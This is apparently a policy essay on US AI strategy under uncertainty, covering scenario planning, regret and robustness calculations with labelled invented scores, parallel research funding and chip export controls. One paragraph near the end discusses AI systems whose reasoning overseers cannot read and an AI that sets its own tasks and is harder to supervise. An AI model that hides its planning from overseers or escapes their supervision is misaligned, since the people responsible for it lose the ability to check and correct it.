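| One | Superintelligence | Hard | Yes | Mobilise almost as if for war, guard chips and model weights as strictly as possible, and talk to Beijing about the danger of losing control of AI |
| Two | Superintelligence | Hard | No | Keep the lead secure, go slowly enough for safety work to keep up, and give trusted allies access |
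| Three | Superintelligence | Easy | Yes | Stay at the frontier, but build much stronger defences against cyberattacks, engineered diseases and other AI-enabled threats |
| Four | Superintelligence | Easy | No | Either hold back from the frontier or use a brief lead to build defences, and compete with China in robotics and exports |
| Five | Levels off | Hard | Yes | Fund research and manufacturing steadily for years, and get AI into wide use at home, in the military and abroad |
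| Six | Levels off | Hard | No | Use a comfortable lead to work on safety and spread the gains, and export selectively |
| Seven | Levels off | Easy | Yes | Innovate at least as fast as China, and finance American data centers and networks around the world |
| Eight | Levels off | Easy | No | Make American and allied systems the world's default, as in the contest over 5G mobile networks |

The government would have to do the most in World One. It might run what Sullivan and Feldman call a "Manhattan Project 2.0", using the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives the president broad power over industry for national defence. The government would have to choose between a single project, which is easier to guard, and several competing labs, which might get results sooner. In World Eight the security case for public spending is much weaker, and companies would invest only what they expected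 to earn back from customers.

Some policies that make sense in one world would be a mistake in another. Secrecy protects a lead in World One but achieves little in World Seven, where Sullivan and Feldman suggest publishing or widely licensing safe versions of American models so that other countries build on those instead of Chinese ones. A single national champion might be worth having in World One but not in World Three, where rivals would soon copy whatever it built. Easy copying would also deter private investors by wiping out their profits. The companies now spending hundreds of billions of dollars a year on data centers presumably expect copying to be hard, or at least slow, but investors often misjudge such things, so this spending is only weak evidence about which world this is.

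Worlds Two and Four may not last long, because China would probably start racing once the United States reached superintelligence. An official who plans for either world also needs a plan for what comes next. In World Three, which sounds like the most chaotic of the eight, Sullivan and Feldman think a US–China agreement on restraint might be more feasible, because both governments would fear terrorists and rogue states getting superintelligence.

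### Choosing a base case

Sullivan and Feldman recommend taking whichever of the eight worlds seems most likely as a base case and asking whether each proposed policy makes sense in it. Officials then consider the worlds in which the country would be most exposed, especially World One, and look for ways to prevent or limit the damage there. The final policy should fit the base case but also hold up in the worst worlds. This favours measures that work in several worlds or that the government can reverse, and counts against any that would do serious harm if the base case turned out to be wrong. The government should also have a plan ready for each world.

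The article doesn't say which world is the base case. In the 2026 PBS interview *Fmr. National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan on China, the U.S. & the AI Race*, Sullivan said the heads of major American labs would say they are living in World One. But he also called easy copying "a totally credible scenario", because Chinese labs had been following American advances quickly through distillation. In the later essay on the "tech high ground", Sullivan plans for decades of competition in computing, biotechnology and clean energy. That plan would suit World Five much better than World One, where the most important events might be over in less time than it takes to open a new battery factory.

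Under this procedure, the official fits the policy to the base case and protects against worse futures, but has no guidance on the difficult question of how much of that fit to give up for protection. Two people could follow the procedure faithfully from the same base case and arrive at very different budgets.

### Planning for the worst

Chorev and Predd (2025), in *America Should Assume the Worst About AI*, put less weight on the most likely future. They argue that national security leaders rarely choose their problems. The September 11 attacks reversed George W. Bush's plan to reduce American commitments abroad, revolutions in the Arab world pulled Barack Obama back into the Middle East, and Russia's invasion of Ukraine ended Joe Biden's hopes of a stable relationship with Moscow. In most of these cases, officials could see the underlying trends but hadn't planned for the worst form those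 trends might take. AI could produce a similar shock this decade, so Chorev and Predd want officials to prepare for one whether or not they expect rapid progress.

RAND practises this kind of planning in its "Day After AGI" exercises, which simulate a meeting of the president's senior national security officials, who must recommend a response to a sudden AI crisis. Girven reports that RAND had run 52 two-hour sessions, each using one of nine scenarios, to find out which decisions and plans a real crisis would require. One common finding, according to RAND's *Planning and Preparedness*, is that a government has to develop the tools and plans for a crisis long before it needs them. Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose a similar approach in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*. They would concentrate on avoiding disaster on the way to AGI and keeping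 options open, without trying to win the race or slow it down.

Preparing for the worst is good advice for contingency plans, since a crisis plan that nobody ever uses takes only some staff time. But it is a poor way to set large budgets, because it ignores how likely the worst is, and anyone who can describe a terrible enough future could then claim any amount of money. The worst cases also conflict, since a desperate race to superintelligence calls for more data centers and the financial crash that Allison fears calls for fewer. Despite what their title suggests, Chorev and Predd probably wouldn't set budgets this way, since they also recommend humility about competing strategies.

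The formal version of worst-case planning is the *maximin* rule, which is to choose the policy whose worst result is the least bad. *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models* (2025), a survey of methods in climate economics, describes this rule as often too conservative.

### Working backward from the decision

Climate planners, water agencies and armies have all made long-term decisions under *deep uncertainty*, where decision-makers don't know, or can't agree on, how actions lead to results or how likely future events are. *Robust decision making* is a method for such cases. Lempert, Popper and colleagues (2013), in *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions*, contrast it with the usual practice of agreeing on a forecast and then choosing the best policy for it. Under that practice, people can end up arguing about the forecast instead of solutions, or agreeing on a wrong forecast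 and choosing a policy that fails.

Robust decision making runs the analysis in the other direction, starting from a proposed policy:

1. The people involved agree on their goals, their options and the things they don't know.
2. A computer model calculates how the policy would perform under hundreds or thousands of combinations of assumptions.
3. Analysts look for what the failures have in common.
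4. Everyone considers changes that would prevent those failures, decides whether they are worth the cost, and runs the test again.

In 2007 RAND used this method to test a Southern California water agency's long-range plan, which hadn't allowed for climate change. The plan failed in about 120 of 200 cases, where failure meant costing at least 20% more than the agency's best estimate. Three of the six uncertainties RAND tested led to high costs, but only when they occurred together: a fall in rain and snow of at least 10%, less of the water soaking into the ground, and more disruption than expected to imported water. RAND then tested a version that began with the same steps but had the agency compare supply with demand every five years and act if the gap grew too large. This cut the failures to about 30, and adding more recycling and storage cut them to 25. Most of the improvement came from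 being ready to revise the plan, which didn't require the agency to resolve doubts about climate change first.

Another case shows how much one assumption can matter. When Congress was debating whether to renew federal terrorism insurance, officials estimated that the programme would cost taxpayers money. They assumed that without it, Congress would pay nothing to uninsured property owners after a large attack. RAND varied this assumption along with 16 others and found that the programme saved money if Congress would otherwise compensate the uninsured at almost any level above zero.

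Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, wants to bring robust decision making to AI governance, where people disagree even more about the forecasts. The water agency had a computer model of rainfall, aquifers and demand, and the climate study *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (2026) had 100 model structures to draw on. The method is harder to apply to AI because nobody has a comparable model of how AI policy affects national power, and running a bad model a thousand times would mostly add false precision.

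But the backward reasoning also works with pencil and paper. Lempert and colleagues suggest asking what one would have to believe to reject option A and choose option B. People who can't agree on the chance of superintelligence may still agree on the threshold at which B becomes the better choice, and then they only have to decide whether the chance is above or below it.

### An example with invented scores

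Suppose an official is choosing among three policies. *Frontier-first* puts nearly all the effort into building and guarding the most advanced models. *Adoption-first* puts it into spreading existing AI at home and abroad. The third is a *mix* of the two. To keep things simple, the example uses only four futures and leaves out whether China is racing. Each policy gets a score from 0 to 100 for how well the United States does under it in each future. **All the scores are invented** to show how the method works.

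| Policy | Fast progress, hard copying | Fast progress, easy copying | Plateau, hard copying | Plateau, easy copying | Average at equal odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier-first | 90 | 50 | 40 | 20 | 50 |
| Adoption-first | 20 | 45 | 60 | 80 | 51.25 |
| Mix | 70 | 55 | 60 | 65 | 62.5 |

The mix has the highest average score, though it is the outright best policy in only one of the four futures. The average depends on the odds assigned to each future, and those odds are a guess. *Regret* can be calculated without odds. It is the gap between a policy's score in a given future and the best policy's score in that future. In the last future, for example, adoption-first scores highest, at 80, and frontier-first scores 20, so frontier-first has a regret of 60.

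| Policy | Fast, hard | Fast, easy | Plateau, hard | Plateau, easy | Greatest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier-first | 0 | 5 | 20 | 60 | 60 |
| Adoption-first | 70 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 70 |
| Mix | 20 | 0 | 0 | 15 | 20 |

An official who chooses the policy with the lowest maximum regret, the rule used in the 2026 climate study, will choose the mix. It is a *robust policy*, one that does acceptably well in many futures.

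The maximin rule also favours the mix here, since its worst score is 55 and the others' worst is 20. But the two rules can favour different policies when every policy does badly in one of the futures. Suppose a war over Taiwan destroyed most of the world's supply of advanced chips, and the three policies scored 10, 12 and 8. Maximin would now favour adoption-first, because its worst score, 12, would be the highest of the three. A difference of a few points in a catastrophe would outweigh everything else in the table. The regret rule would still favour the mix by a wide margin. The mix's regret in the war would be only 4, because no policy could have done much better.

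### When concentration is right

If the official is willing to use odds, the next thing to work out is how likely the first future must be before frontier-first beats the mix. In that future frontier-first is 20 points better. In the other three the mix is better by 5, 20 and 45 points, or 23.3 on average. If p is the probability of the first future and the other three share the rest equally, frontier-first has the higher expected score when

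20 × p > 23.3 × (1 − p),

which means when p is more than about 54%. Someone who thinks fast progress and hard copying are more likely than that to occur together should concentrate on the frontier, at least if the scores are right.

The answer depends heavily on how badly the mix does in the first future. Suppose dividing the effort is much more damaging there, and the mix scores 40 instead of 70. Frontier-first is then 50 points better in that future, and the threshold falls to 23.3 ÷ 73.3, or about 32%. Frontier-first can therefore be the better choice even when the future it suits is less likely than not. The mix is still the better choice under the regret rule, because its greatest regret is now 50, against 60 for frontier-first. But the regret rule ignores probabilities, so an official who has some idea of them shouldn't follow it automatically. If the first future had a 50% chance,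 choosing the mix would lower the expected score by about 13 points.

The 10–65% range for the probability of superintelligence by the end of 2029 can serve as a proxy for the odds of fast progress. If hard and easy copying are equally likely at any pace, frontier-first beats the cheap mix only when fast progress is more than 81% likely, which is outside the range. It beats the costly mix when fast progress is more than 59% likely, which is within the range. So people as far apart as Erdil and Kokotajlo could both support a cheap mix, but their disagreement matters when choosing between frontier-first and a costly one. Both thresholds fall as hard copying becomes more likely, reaching 69% and 45% when its probability is 70%.

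Estimating what a mix of policies would require may be more useful than spending another year arguing about timelines. Many adoption measures, such as training nurses to use AI or simplifying military purchasing, take almost no resources that a frontier lab could have used. Public research on other technical paths is also cheap by comparison. Doubling the federal government's 2025 spending on nondefense AI research would cost about half of one percent of what the four largest American spenders planned for 2026. But a rule that diverted a fifth of the labs' chips to other uses could shrink the lead by far more than a fifth if AI speeds up AI research enough, as in the more extreme of RAND's simulations.

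Concentration also becomes more attractive if the government can undo it. If a government starts with frontier-first but can switch to the mix when another future appears, recovering half of the lost points, the original 54% threshold falls to 37%. But if a government that starts with the mix can switch to frontier-first just as easily when the first future appears, the threshold returns to 54%. The threshold therefore depends on which mistake is harder to correct. Supporters of frontier spending would say that a government can always spread AI later but may never recover a lost lead. Opponents could reply that foreign customers who have built their systems on Chinese models, or American factories that have closed, won't come back quickly either.

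### Ways the method can go wrong

The answers to Sullivan and Feldman's questions probably aren't independent. AI that speeds up its own research could make progress fast and also make catching up hard, because the lab with the most chips would gain the most. But stronger models also give copiers better answers to learn from, so fast progress could make copying easier. If an official gives fast progress and hard copying a 60% chance each, the chance of both together, which is the first future, could be anywhere from 20% to 60%. Multiplying the two gives 36%, which is right only if they are independent. Frontier-first ties with the costly mix if the chance is 20% and wins by 12 points if it is 60%. Officials would do better to estimate the odds of whole futures than to multiply the odds of separate answers.

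American policy can also change which future comes about, as Sullivan and Feldman acknowledge. Frontier-first might make it more likely that copying is hard, through secrecy and tighter export controls, which counts somewhat in its favor. But if the futures in the example started out equally likely, frontier-first would have to raise the chance of the first one from 25% to about 48% just to match the mix's average of 62.5.

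A policy might also have low regret because it helped bring about a worse world. If a crash programme frightened Beijing into racing, the United States would move from World Two to World One, where a crash programme is the right policy. Its regret would then be zero, although the country would have been safer in World Two with a more modest policy. Regret compares policies only within a given world, so it misses this harm. The official also has to compare the worlds themselves and consider how much more likely each policy makes the bad ones.

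The scores are a harder problem because they combine predictions with judgments about what is worth having. Sullivan and Feldman count national security, widely shared prosperity and democratic values as success. *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates* (Predd, Baker and colleagues, 2026) starts from the goal that people keep meaningful control over their lives alongside AI, with enough stability between rival powers to make that possible. Someone who cares mainly about staying ahead of China might give frontier-first 90 in the first future, while someone who counts the danger of losing control of a hurriedly built superintelligence might give it 60. If that score is 60, the original mix beats frontier-first in all four futures, so it comes out ahead whatever the odds. Officials who argue about when superintelligence will arrive may really disagree about that score.

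A single number also can't show who gains and who loses. A policy can score 70 because everyone is somewhat better off, or because a few companies' enormous wealth raises the average. Averaging also gives 20 points lost in a catastrophe the same weight as 20 points lost in a good year. The official may want to rule out any policy that carries more than a small chance of irreversible outcomes, such as the loss of human control, before comparing the average scores of the rest.

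Finally, whoever designs the table can influence the result by choosing which futures to include and how to divide them. If the first future is left out as science fiction, adoption-first wins on both measures, with an average of 61.7 against 60 for the mix and a greatest regret of 10 against 15. If the fourth is left out instead, frontier-first ties with the mix on greatest regret, at 20 each. The designer could also split the first future into four versions, perhaps with different dates for superintelligence, and give all seven futures equal odds. Frontier-first would then have the highest average, 67.1 against 65.7 for the mix, without any new evidence about AI. Splitting a future doesn't affect the regrets as long as the scores stay the same, so comparing averages with regrets can help reveal when a split has changed the result.

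The choice of questions matters just as much. CFG's *The future of AI*, a set of scenarios written with European policymakers in mind, also distinguishes fast progress from gradual. But its other main question is whether one dominant actor controls advanced AI or many compete, so it gives far more attention to the power of companies than the eight worlds do. Segal also focuses on that power, and warns that the labs understand their technology better than the governments that regulate them. In the eight worlds, the United States is largely a single competitor, so a policy that gave one American company enormous power could do well in all of them.

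Anthropic's two scenarios for 2028 are less useful for testing policy because they differ in the policies the United States chooses. In one, the United States tightens export controls, acts against distillation and speeds up adoption, and democracies set the rules for AI. In the other, it fails to act, and Chinese labs catch up. Neither scenario shows tighter controls going badly. A fair test would apply the same controls in a world where China had already built a good supply of its own chips.

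As a precaution, people who disagree can fill in the table separately before anyone calculates a result. A supporter of frontier spending and a supporter of adoption would each have to write down which futures they consider possible, how each policy would do in them, and what they count as success. They can argue about the odds where their scores match, but if two scores differ by 30 points, they should ask each other why before going further.

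## Dividing research money among technical paths

An official who decides to hedge still has to choose how much research money to give to technical paths other than language models. Economists studied a similar question early in the Cold War, when the US Air Force had to pick aircraft and missile designs before anyone knew which would work.

### Why a second prototype can pay for itself

*The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts* (Nelson 1959), a RAND memorandum, recommended starting several competing projects in the early, cheap stages of development. This makes most sense when the advance is large, nobody can tell which design is best, and a prototype costs little compared with the finished system.

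Richard Nelson's best-known example, from a 1961 article, concerns a fighter aircraft. Scherer (2011), in *Parallel R&D Paths Revisited*, goes through the numbers. Each prototype costs $10 million and takes 20 months. There is a 40% chance that the tests reveal a good design, which needs another $50 million and 20 months. Otherwise the design is a poor one, which engineers can still finish for $100 million in 50 months. With one prototype, the expected cost in millions of dollars is

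10 + 0.4 × 50 + 0.6 × 100 = 90,

and the expected time is 58 months. With two prototypes, the chance that both are poor is 0.6 × 0.6, or 36%, so the expected cost is

20 + 0.64 × 50 + 0.36 × 100 = 88,

and the expected time falls to about 51 months. The second prototype pays for itself because the Air Force is less likely to get stuck with a poor design. A third saves another four months but raises the cost to almost $91 million. If each month of delay costs $1 million, three prototypes are best and a fourth is a waste.

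Scherer points out that Nelson left out a cheaper option: building one prototype at a time and starting again whenever the result is poor. With up to three attempts, the expected cost is only about $80 million, but the work takes almost 66 months. Running projects side by side is therefore mainly a way to save time, and its value depends on how much an early success is worth. Scherer later calculated that a compromise, starting a second batch of projects only if the first fails, was much more profitable than running everything at once. Splitting the work into three or four batches added little.

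Alternatives to language models clearly meet Nelson's first two conditions. It is less clear that they meet the third, because researchers may not learn much from a cheap prototype of an AI method. A test flight shows whether an aircraft handles well, but the small language models of 2019 gave few people reason to expect that their successors would solve famous open problems in mathematics seven years later.

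### Several routes to the atomic bomb

The Manhattan Project, the wartime US effort to build an atomic bomb, is the standard historical case for parallel research. A bomb needed either uranium-235, which makes up less than 1% of natural uranium and is very hard to separate from the rest, or plutonium, a new element that reactors could produce. By Scherer's account, in May 1942 officials were supporting five ways of making bomb material, each expected to cost about $100 million. James Conant, one of the project's leaders, didn't want to drop any of them yet because all five looked equally promising. He warned that anyone who discarded two or three "may be betting on the slower horse unconsciously".

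The caution was reasonable, since the apparent ranking of the methods changed several times between 1940 and 1943. The centrifuge was among the favourites in December 1941. Officials cancelled its production plant within a year, but decades later it became the method that poorer countries prefer.

*The strategy of parallel approaches in projects with unforeseeable uncertainty* (Lenfle, 2011) describes how close the project came to failing anyway. By the spring of 1944, neither of the two uranium methods that the managers had kept was enriching the metal enough. Measurements on plutonium from a reactor then showed that its atoms split spontaneously too often for the planned bomb, a gun that fired one piece of metal into another. The gun design could still use uranium, but the project did not have enough enriched uranium for it, and it had no design that would work with plutonium.

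General Leslie Groves, the project's director, responded by adding a uranium method that the managers had rejected at the start. Thermal diffusion could enrich uranium only slightly, but it gave the other two plants a better starting material, and the three methods were used in sequence. Robert Oppenheimer, who ran the Los Alamos laboratory, reorganised it in two weeks around a backup design in which explosives crush a ball of plutonium. The Hiroshima bomb used the uranium gun, and the Nagasaki bomb used the backup design.

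Some of this applies to AI. Early rankings of methods are unreliable, and methods that start as rivals can be more valuable together. Today's leading models already combine language modelling with reinforcement learning, which developed as a separate field. Oppenheimer's way of closing a path is also worth copying. When the plutonium gun failed, he wanted to stop the work so that the laboratory could resume it within the next month without losing more than a month or permanently losing essential people.

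Other features of the project don't carry over. Nelson advised learning cheaply and then concentrating, but by November 1942 the project's leaders had decided to skip pilot plants and go straight from research to full-scale production. They had almost unlimited money and controlled the whole effort, whereas competing companies own most of America's AI chips. The physicists also knew what they were trying to build and that it was possible in principle, while AI researchers don't agree on what would count as AGI. The uranium methods were easy to combine because they all produced the same substance, so slightly enriched uranium from one could be fed into another. A half-finished world model can't be fed into a language model in the same way.

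Only urgency could justify so much expense, and the urgency came from fear of a German bomb. According to the Department of Energy's *Manhattan Project* (2010), an official history, Germany was little closer to a bomb at the end of the war than at the beginning. Popp, de Klerk and Reed concluded in 2026 that a uranium bomb was beyond wartime Germany's means, but that it might have built a few plutonium bombs if it had started a determined project by about mid-1940. The choice of route can therefore decide whether a poorer rival can compete at all. This matters for AI policy because China has a seventh of America's compute.

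### How much the alternatives add

Suppose the goal is AI that can do most cognitive work by 2040, and language models have a 70% chance of reaching it. Three alternatives have a 10% chance each. **These figures are invented.** If all four paths succeed or fail independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − 0.3 × 0.9³ ≈ 78%,

where 0.3 is the chance that language models fail and 0.9³ is the chance that all three alternatives fail. The alternatives have added about 8 points.

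The alternatives add less if they share obstacles with language models, such as a shortage of chips or investors. Suppose each of the three has only a 5% chance of succeeding if language models fail. The chance that at least one path succeeds is then 1 − 0.3 × 0.95³, or about 74%, only 4 points more than with language models alone.

In general, the gain is

(1 − P) × [1 − (1 − q)ⁿ],

where P is the main path's chance of success, n is the number of alternatives, and q is the chance that each one succeeds once the main path has failed. The gain shrinks in proportion as the main path's chance of failure shrinks.

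| Chance that language models succeed | Total with three independent alternatives | Total if the alternatives share obstacles |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 49% (19 points more) | 40% (10 points more) |
| 70% | 78% (8 points more) | 74% (4 points more) |
| 95% | 96.4% (1.4 points more) | 95.7% (0.7 points more) |

Funding alternatives helps most when the main path is doubtful and the alternatives would fail for different reasons. They need to differ from one another as well as from language models. If all three relied on the same unproven idea, and so succeeded or failed together, they would add 3 points in the first example, the same as one alone.

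Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* places AI methods on an evolutionary tree, which runs from the neural networks of the 1950s through modern deep learning in about 2010 to the transformer in 2017. Most world models branch off after 2010, so they probably share many of the strengths and weaknesses of language models. Systems built on explicit rules, or on chips that imitate neurons, branch off earlier. Their failures are more likely to have separate causes, but they are also more likely to fail. An official shouldn't fund a method only because it is different, since one with a 1% chance of working adds almost nothing to the overall chance of success.

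The table also leaves out any harm to the main path from funding the alternatives. If language models start with a 70% chance of success, funding three independent alternatives is worthwhile unless it lowers that chance below about 59%. If the alternatives share obstacles, the limit is 65%. For a main path that starts at 95%, the limits are 93% for independent alternatives and 94% for those that share obstacles. University grants would not lower the main path's chance nearly that much, but diverting a large share of the companies' chips might.

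### What Washington pays for now

The Genesis Mission, which President Trump launched in November 2025 to speed up scientific discovery with AI, provides very little of this hedge. The Department of Energy's *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects* (2026) reports that the department chose 278 projects in July 2026, 168 of them led by universities. The call for proposals offered $293 million, or about $1 million a project. The largest award is $60 million over three years for using AI to build nuclear facilities faster and run them more cheaply.

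In October the Department of Energy announced 12 more awards, worth $159 million. *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026) describes a digital model of a fusion device, a system for managing underground geothermal reservoirs, and a database of RNA structures five times larger than the present one. Despite the title, the projects apply AI to science and aren't attempts to find another route to general AI. As a by-product, researchers may learn something from a few of them about neural networks with physical laws built in, one of the alternatives that RAND favours.

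Genesis may even tie university scientists more closely to the current path. The department gives the teams access to AI models and agent software from industry partners. In October, 11 companies also promised $2.4 billion in AI tools and compute credits to the consortium that supports the programme (Wilkinson, 2026, *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits*). That is about eight times the amount in the government's call for proposals. Nvidia pledged $1 billion, the chipmaker AMD $500 million and OpenAI $200 million. Scientists tend to design projects around the tools they can get free. But Nvidia and AMD chips can run almost any kind of neural network, so the effect of the credits depends a good deal on their terms.

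The federal government has also recently announced funding for neighbouring technologies. On the same day as the companies' pledge, the White House announced that the Department of Energy and the National Science Foundation (NSF) would invest in autonomous laboratories. The Pentagon announced roughly $350 million for quantum computing, some of it for a programme at DARPA, its advanced research agency. Like biotechnology, quantum computing is a hedge in case AI as a whole disappoints.

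Civilian funding for real alternatives has to come out of a small budget. A tenth of 2025 federal spending on nondefense AI research would be about $330 million, a third of what LeCun's start-up has raised.

### What RAND and CSET recommend

According to AEI, RAND recommended a portfolio in 2025 in which alternative technologies would supplement language models. Georgetown's CSET goes further in *Chinese Critiques of Large Language Models*, which calls for replacing the "monoculture of LLM research" with government and institutional support for several approaches to general AI. It also recommends following Chinese research more closely through public sources. William Hannas, the paper's lead author and once the CIA's senior expert on such sources, has since criticised plans that rely on more data centers. "Competing approaches are needed", he told Newsweek in a profile that CSET quotes.

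Part of CSET's argument is that commercial interest in language models would slow any switch to another method, because it has already made it harder for American academics to work on anything else. This is a good reason to keep some experts in each field. Even if their own projects never succeed, they could recognise a breakthrough elsewhere and help American companies reproduce it.

Other parts of the argument are weaker now than in January 2025, when CSET thought language models might be good enough for cover letters and travel itineraries but saw no theoretical basis for expecting them to learn to reason. An official who gave language models a 40% chance of success then and gives them 70% now should value the hedge half as much, because their chance of failure has fallen from 60% to 30%.

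CSET also compares alternative AI to solar panels, which China came to dominate after its government invested in them early this century. But solar cells already worked when Beijing backed them, and much of China's success came from mass production, so the example supports scaling more than brain-inspired AI.

### What public money could add

Companies already compete on the main path, and some of their work is duplicated. *Rivalry and the Excessive Allocation of Resources to Research*, a theoretical paper, finds that some duplication is useful when success is uncertain, but that competing firms may still do too much of it. Scherer, however, notes that society usually gains more from an invention than the inventor does, so more paths are worth trying than companies will pay for. AI could have both problems, with too many firms on the path that promises early profits and too few on the others.

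A government with a few hundred million dollars to spend should leave building larger language models to companies. It can do more good by funding basic research that no firm could keep to itself, chips for university researchers, and small, demanding tests of rival methods.

For example, an agency could give ten teams $20 million each for two years, then give the best three $100 million each, and finally put $500 million into one of them. The programme would cost $1 billion. Spread over six years, its annual cost would be about 5% of the 2025 budget for nondefense AI research. Scherer's results suggest reserving money for a second batch in case all ten teams fail.

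The agency would need stopping rules, and it should write them before the teams have staff and political friends to protect. A rule that compared the alternatives with the best language model would eliminate all of them at once, because language models have had so much more money. It would be fairer to measure how fast each method improves with compute. Suppose an alternative makes twice as many errors as a language model of the same size, but each tenfold increase in compute cuts its errors by 40%, compared with 20% for the language model. It catches up after n tenfold increases, where

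2 × 0.6ⁿ = 0.8ⁿ,

so n is about 2.4, which means roughly 260 times as much compute. That is expensive but possible, and the agency should continue. If each tenfold increase cut the alternative's errors by only 25%, catching up would take more than ten of them, and the agency should stop. Such trends can bend, so it would have to check them again at each larger size.

Most of the teams would fail even if the agency chose well. Scherer reports that the most profitable tenth of innovations bring in between 48% and 93% of all profits in the samples studied. A programme may be working properly even if nine out of ten teams fail, but its director will have trouble explaining that to Congress.

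### The case against spreading the money

Sceptics can point to the history of AI, in which general methods that learn from more data and compute have usually beaten methods that depend on researchers' own ideas about thinking. This counts heavily against systems that rely on hand-written concepts and rules, but much less against world models or learning from experience, which also improve with compute. AlphaZero, which taught itself chess, is one of the best examples of a general method winning, and it isn't a language model. Neural networks were themselves a neglected alternative for decades before deep learning became widely used. But they are an example of a neglected idea that succeeded, and their history doesn't show how many others researchers pursued without success.

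Another objection is that spreading a little money over many projects achieves nothing. Projects the size of an average Genesis award, about $1 million, would mostly be too small to show how a new method behaves as it grows. Twenty million dollars is still tiny by industry standards, but it would pay for at least 200 experiments the size of Patel's comparison of training data and model designs. If the budget can't give ten teams $20 million each, it would be better to give that much to four. RAND's research in the 1950s found that the benefit of extra parallel trials fell quickly after the third or fourth, according to Lenfle.

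Private investors are also funding alternatives. The start-ups that Transformer profiled and a few similar companies have raised about as much as the government spends on nondefense AI research in a year. This is a good reason for the government not to fund another large world-model company. But nearly all of that money has gone to world models and learning from experience, and very little to neurosymbolic systems. Start-ups also have little reason to publish their failures, whereas a public programme could require researchers to do so, which would save others from repeating failed work.

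Safety is the objection funding agencies are most likely to overlook. Language models do much of their reasoning in words people can read, which gives overseers imperfect evidence of the models' goals. Overseers would lose that evidence with a system that plans using lists of numbers, and a system that learns only by maximizing a score might never pick up ordinary human values. Zhu Songchun, the Beijing critic of language models, wants general AI to set its own tasks and follow built-in values. CSET presents this partly as a proposal for managing safety, but an AI that sets its own tasks sounds harder to supervise. An agency could make each larger grant depend on evidence that people can inspect and correct the system, and spend part of the first $20 million on research into how to do so.

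Published research would help China too. If a new method needs a lot of compute, the United States would probably gain more from publication because it can use the method on a larger scale. A method that needs very little compute, which is the goal of some brain-inspired designs, would remove much of the American advantage in chips. If the United States refused to fund such work, a Chinese laboratory could still succeed at it, and American officials would learn about the method later. They should probably fund it at the testing stage and, before awarding any larger grant, decide how much of the work to publish.

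## Setting chip export controls when their effect is uncertain

Chip export controls depend more than any other US policy toward China on AI development staying on its current technical path. If better AI keeps requiring vast amounts of advanced compute, a chip shortage could hold Chinese labs back for years. But if someone finds a method that needs far less, the controls will have achieved little and lost American companies a large market.

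### From fewer chips to weaker models

The controls are supposed to work in three steps, each of which can fail. US rules keep advanced chips out of China, Chinese labs therefore have less compute, and as a result they build weaker models or run fewer copies of them.

In the first step, smugglers may get chips through. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) cites reports of $12 billion in chip deals between Nvidia and Megaspeed, a Singapore-based data center company. Some of those chips may have gone on to China. In the second step, a lab can get compute without importing chips, by buying from Huawei or renting time in another country's data center. *Insight into the U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Update*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that the Chinese company iFlytek rented access to Nvidia's A100 chips through third parties.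 In the third step, efficient algorithms or distillation let a lab build a strong model with less compute, and a different technical path might need much less.

A rough calculation shows how much these failures matter. The world's stock of AI compute grows about 3.3-fold a year. If a country's models depended only on its own stock, its lag would be

months behind = 12 × ln(R) ÷ ln(3.3),

where R is the leader's compute divided by the follower's. The United States has about seven times China's compute, which implies a lag of 20 months. Released Chinese models are actually three to nine months behind. Rented chips and the workarounds in the third step probably explain much of the difference. Another reason is that American companies use a large part of their compute to serve customers, which does little for their next model.

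### Four years of changing thresholds

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issues US chip export controls. On October 7, 2022, it stopped Nvidia and AMD from selling their best AI chips to China and restricted the machines China would need to make its own. CSIS's *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI* called the policy a landmark in US–China relations.

The chip rule applied only to chips that exceeded limits on both calculating speed and the speed at which they exchange data with other chips. Nvidia slowed the connections on one of its best chips and sold it in China as the H800, which DeepSeek used to train its V3 and R1 models. CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall* concludes that BIS put too much weight on connection speed and underestimated what a lab could do with large numbers of weaker chips.

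In October 2023 BIS dropped the connection limit and relied mainly on *total processing performance* (TPP):

TPP = trillions of operations per second × bits in each operation.

Nvidia then designed the H20 for China. Its TPP is low, at about 2,400, but its memory is fast, so it is better at running models than at training them. In December 2024 BIS extended the controls to fast memory chips. It also added 140 organisations in four Asian countries to its blacklist, according to CSIS's *Understanding the Biden Administration’s Updated Export Controls*. A month later the Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required licences for advanced chips worldwide. The Trump administration never enforced it.

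The controls then changed direction several times. In April 2025 the Trump administration required a licence for the H20, leaving Nvidia with billions of dollars of unsold stock. In August it let sales resume in return for 15% of the revenue. Late that year, Trump promised to allow sales of the H200, which has a TPP of about 15,800, more than six times the H20's.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) carried out the promise on January 15. BIS would now review applications case by case, instead of presuming denial, for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. Sellers had to show that American customers wouldn't wait longer for their orders, and an independent US laboratory had to test the chips. Shipments of a product to China couldn't exceed half of that product's shipments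 to American customers. The chips also passed through the United States so the government could collect a 25% tariff, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026).

Nvidia also needed Beijing's permission. In July, deliveries were still negligible, as Li (2026) reported in *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal*. A month later, James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, described the first deliveries to ByteDance and Tencent. Each company could buy perhaps 100,000 chips under its American licence, but most of the chips had to stay outside mainland China. This requirement was hard to reconcile with the January rule, which still presumed that licences for Chinese companies' sites abroad would be refused.

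Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips and related products to China in the quarter that ended on October 25, according to Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). If each chip cost $30,000, that would be at most 80,000 chips, less than a twentieth of OpenAI's estimated stock of chips at the end of the year.

### What changed in November 2026

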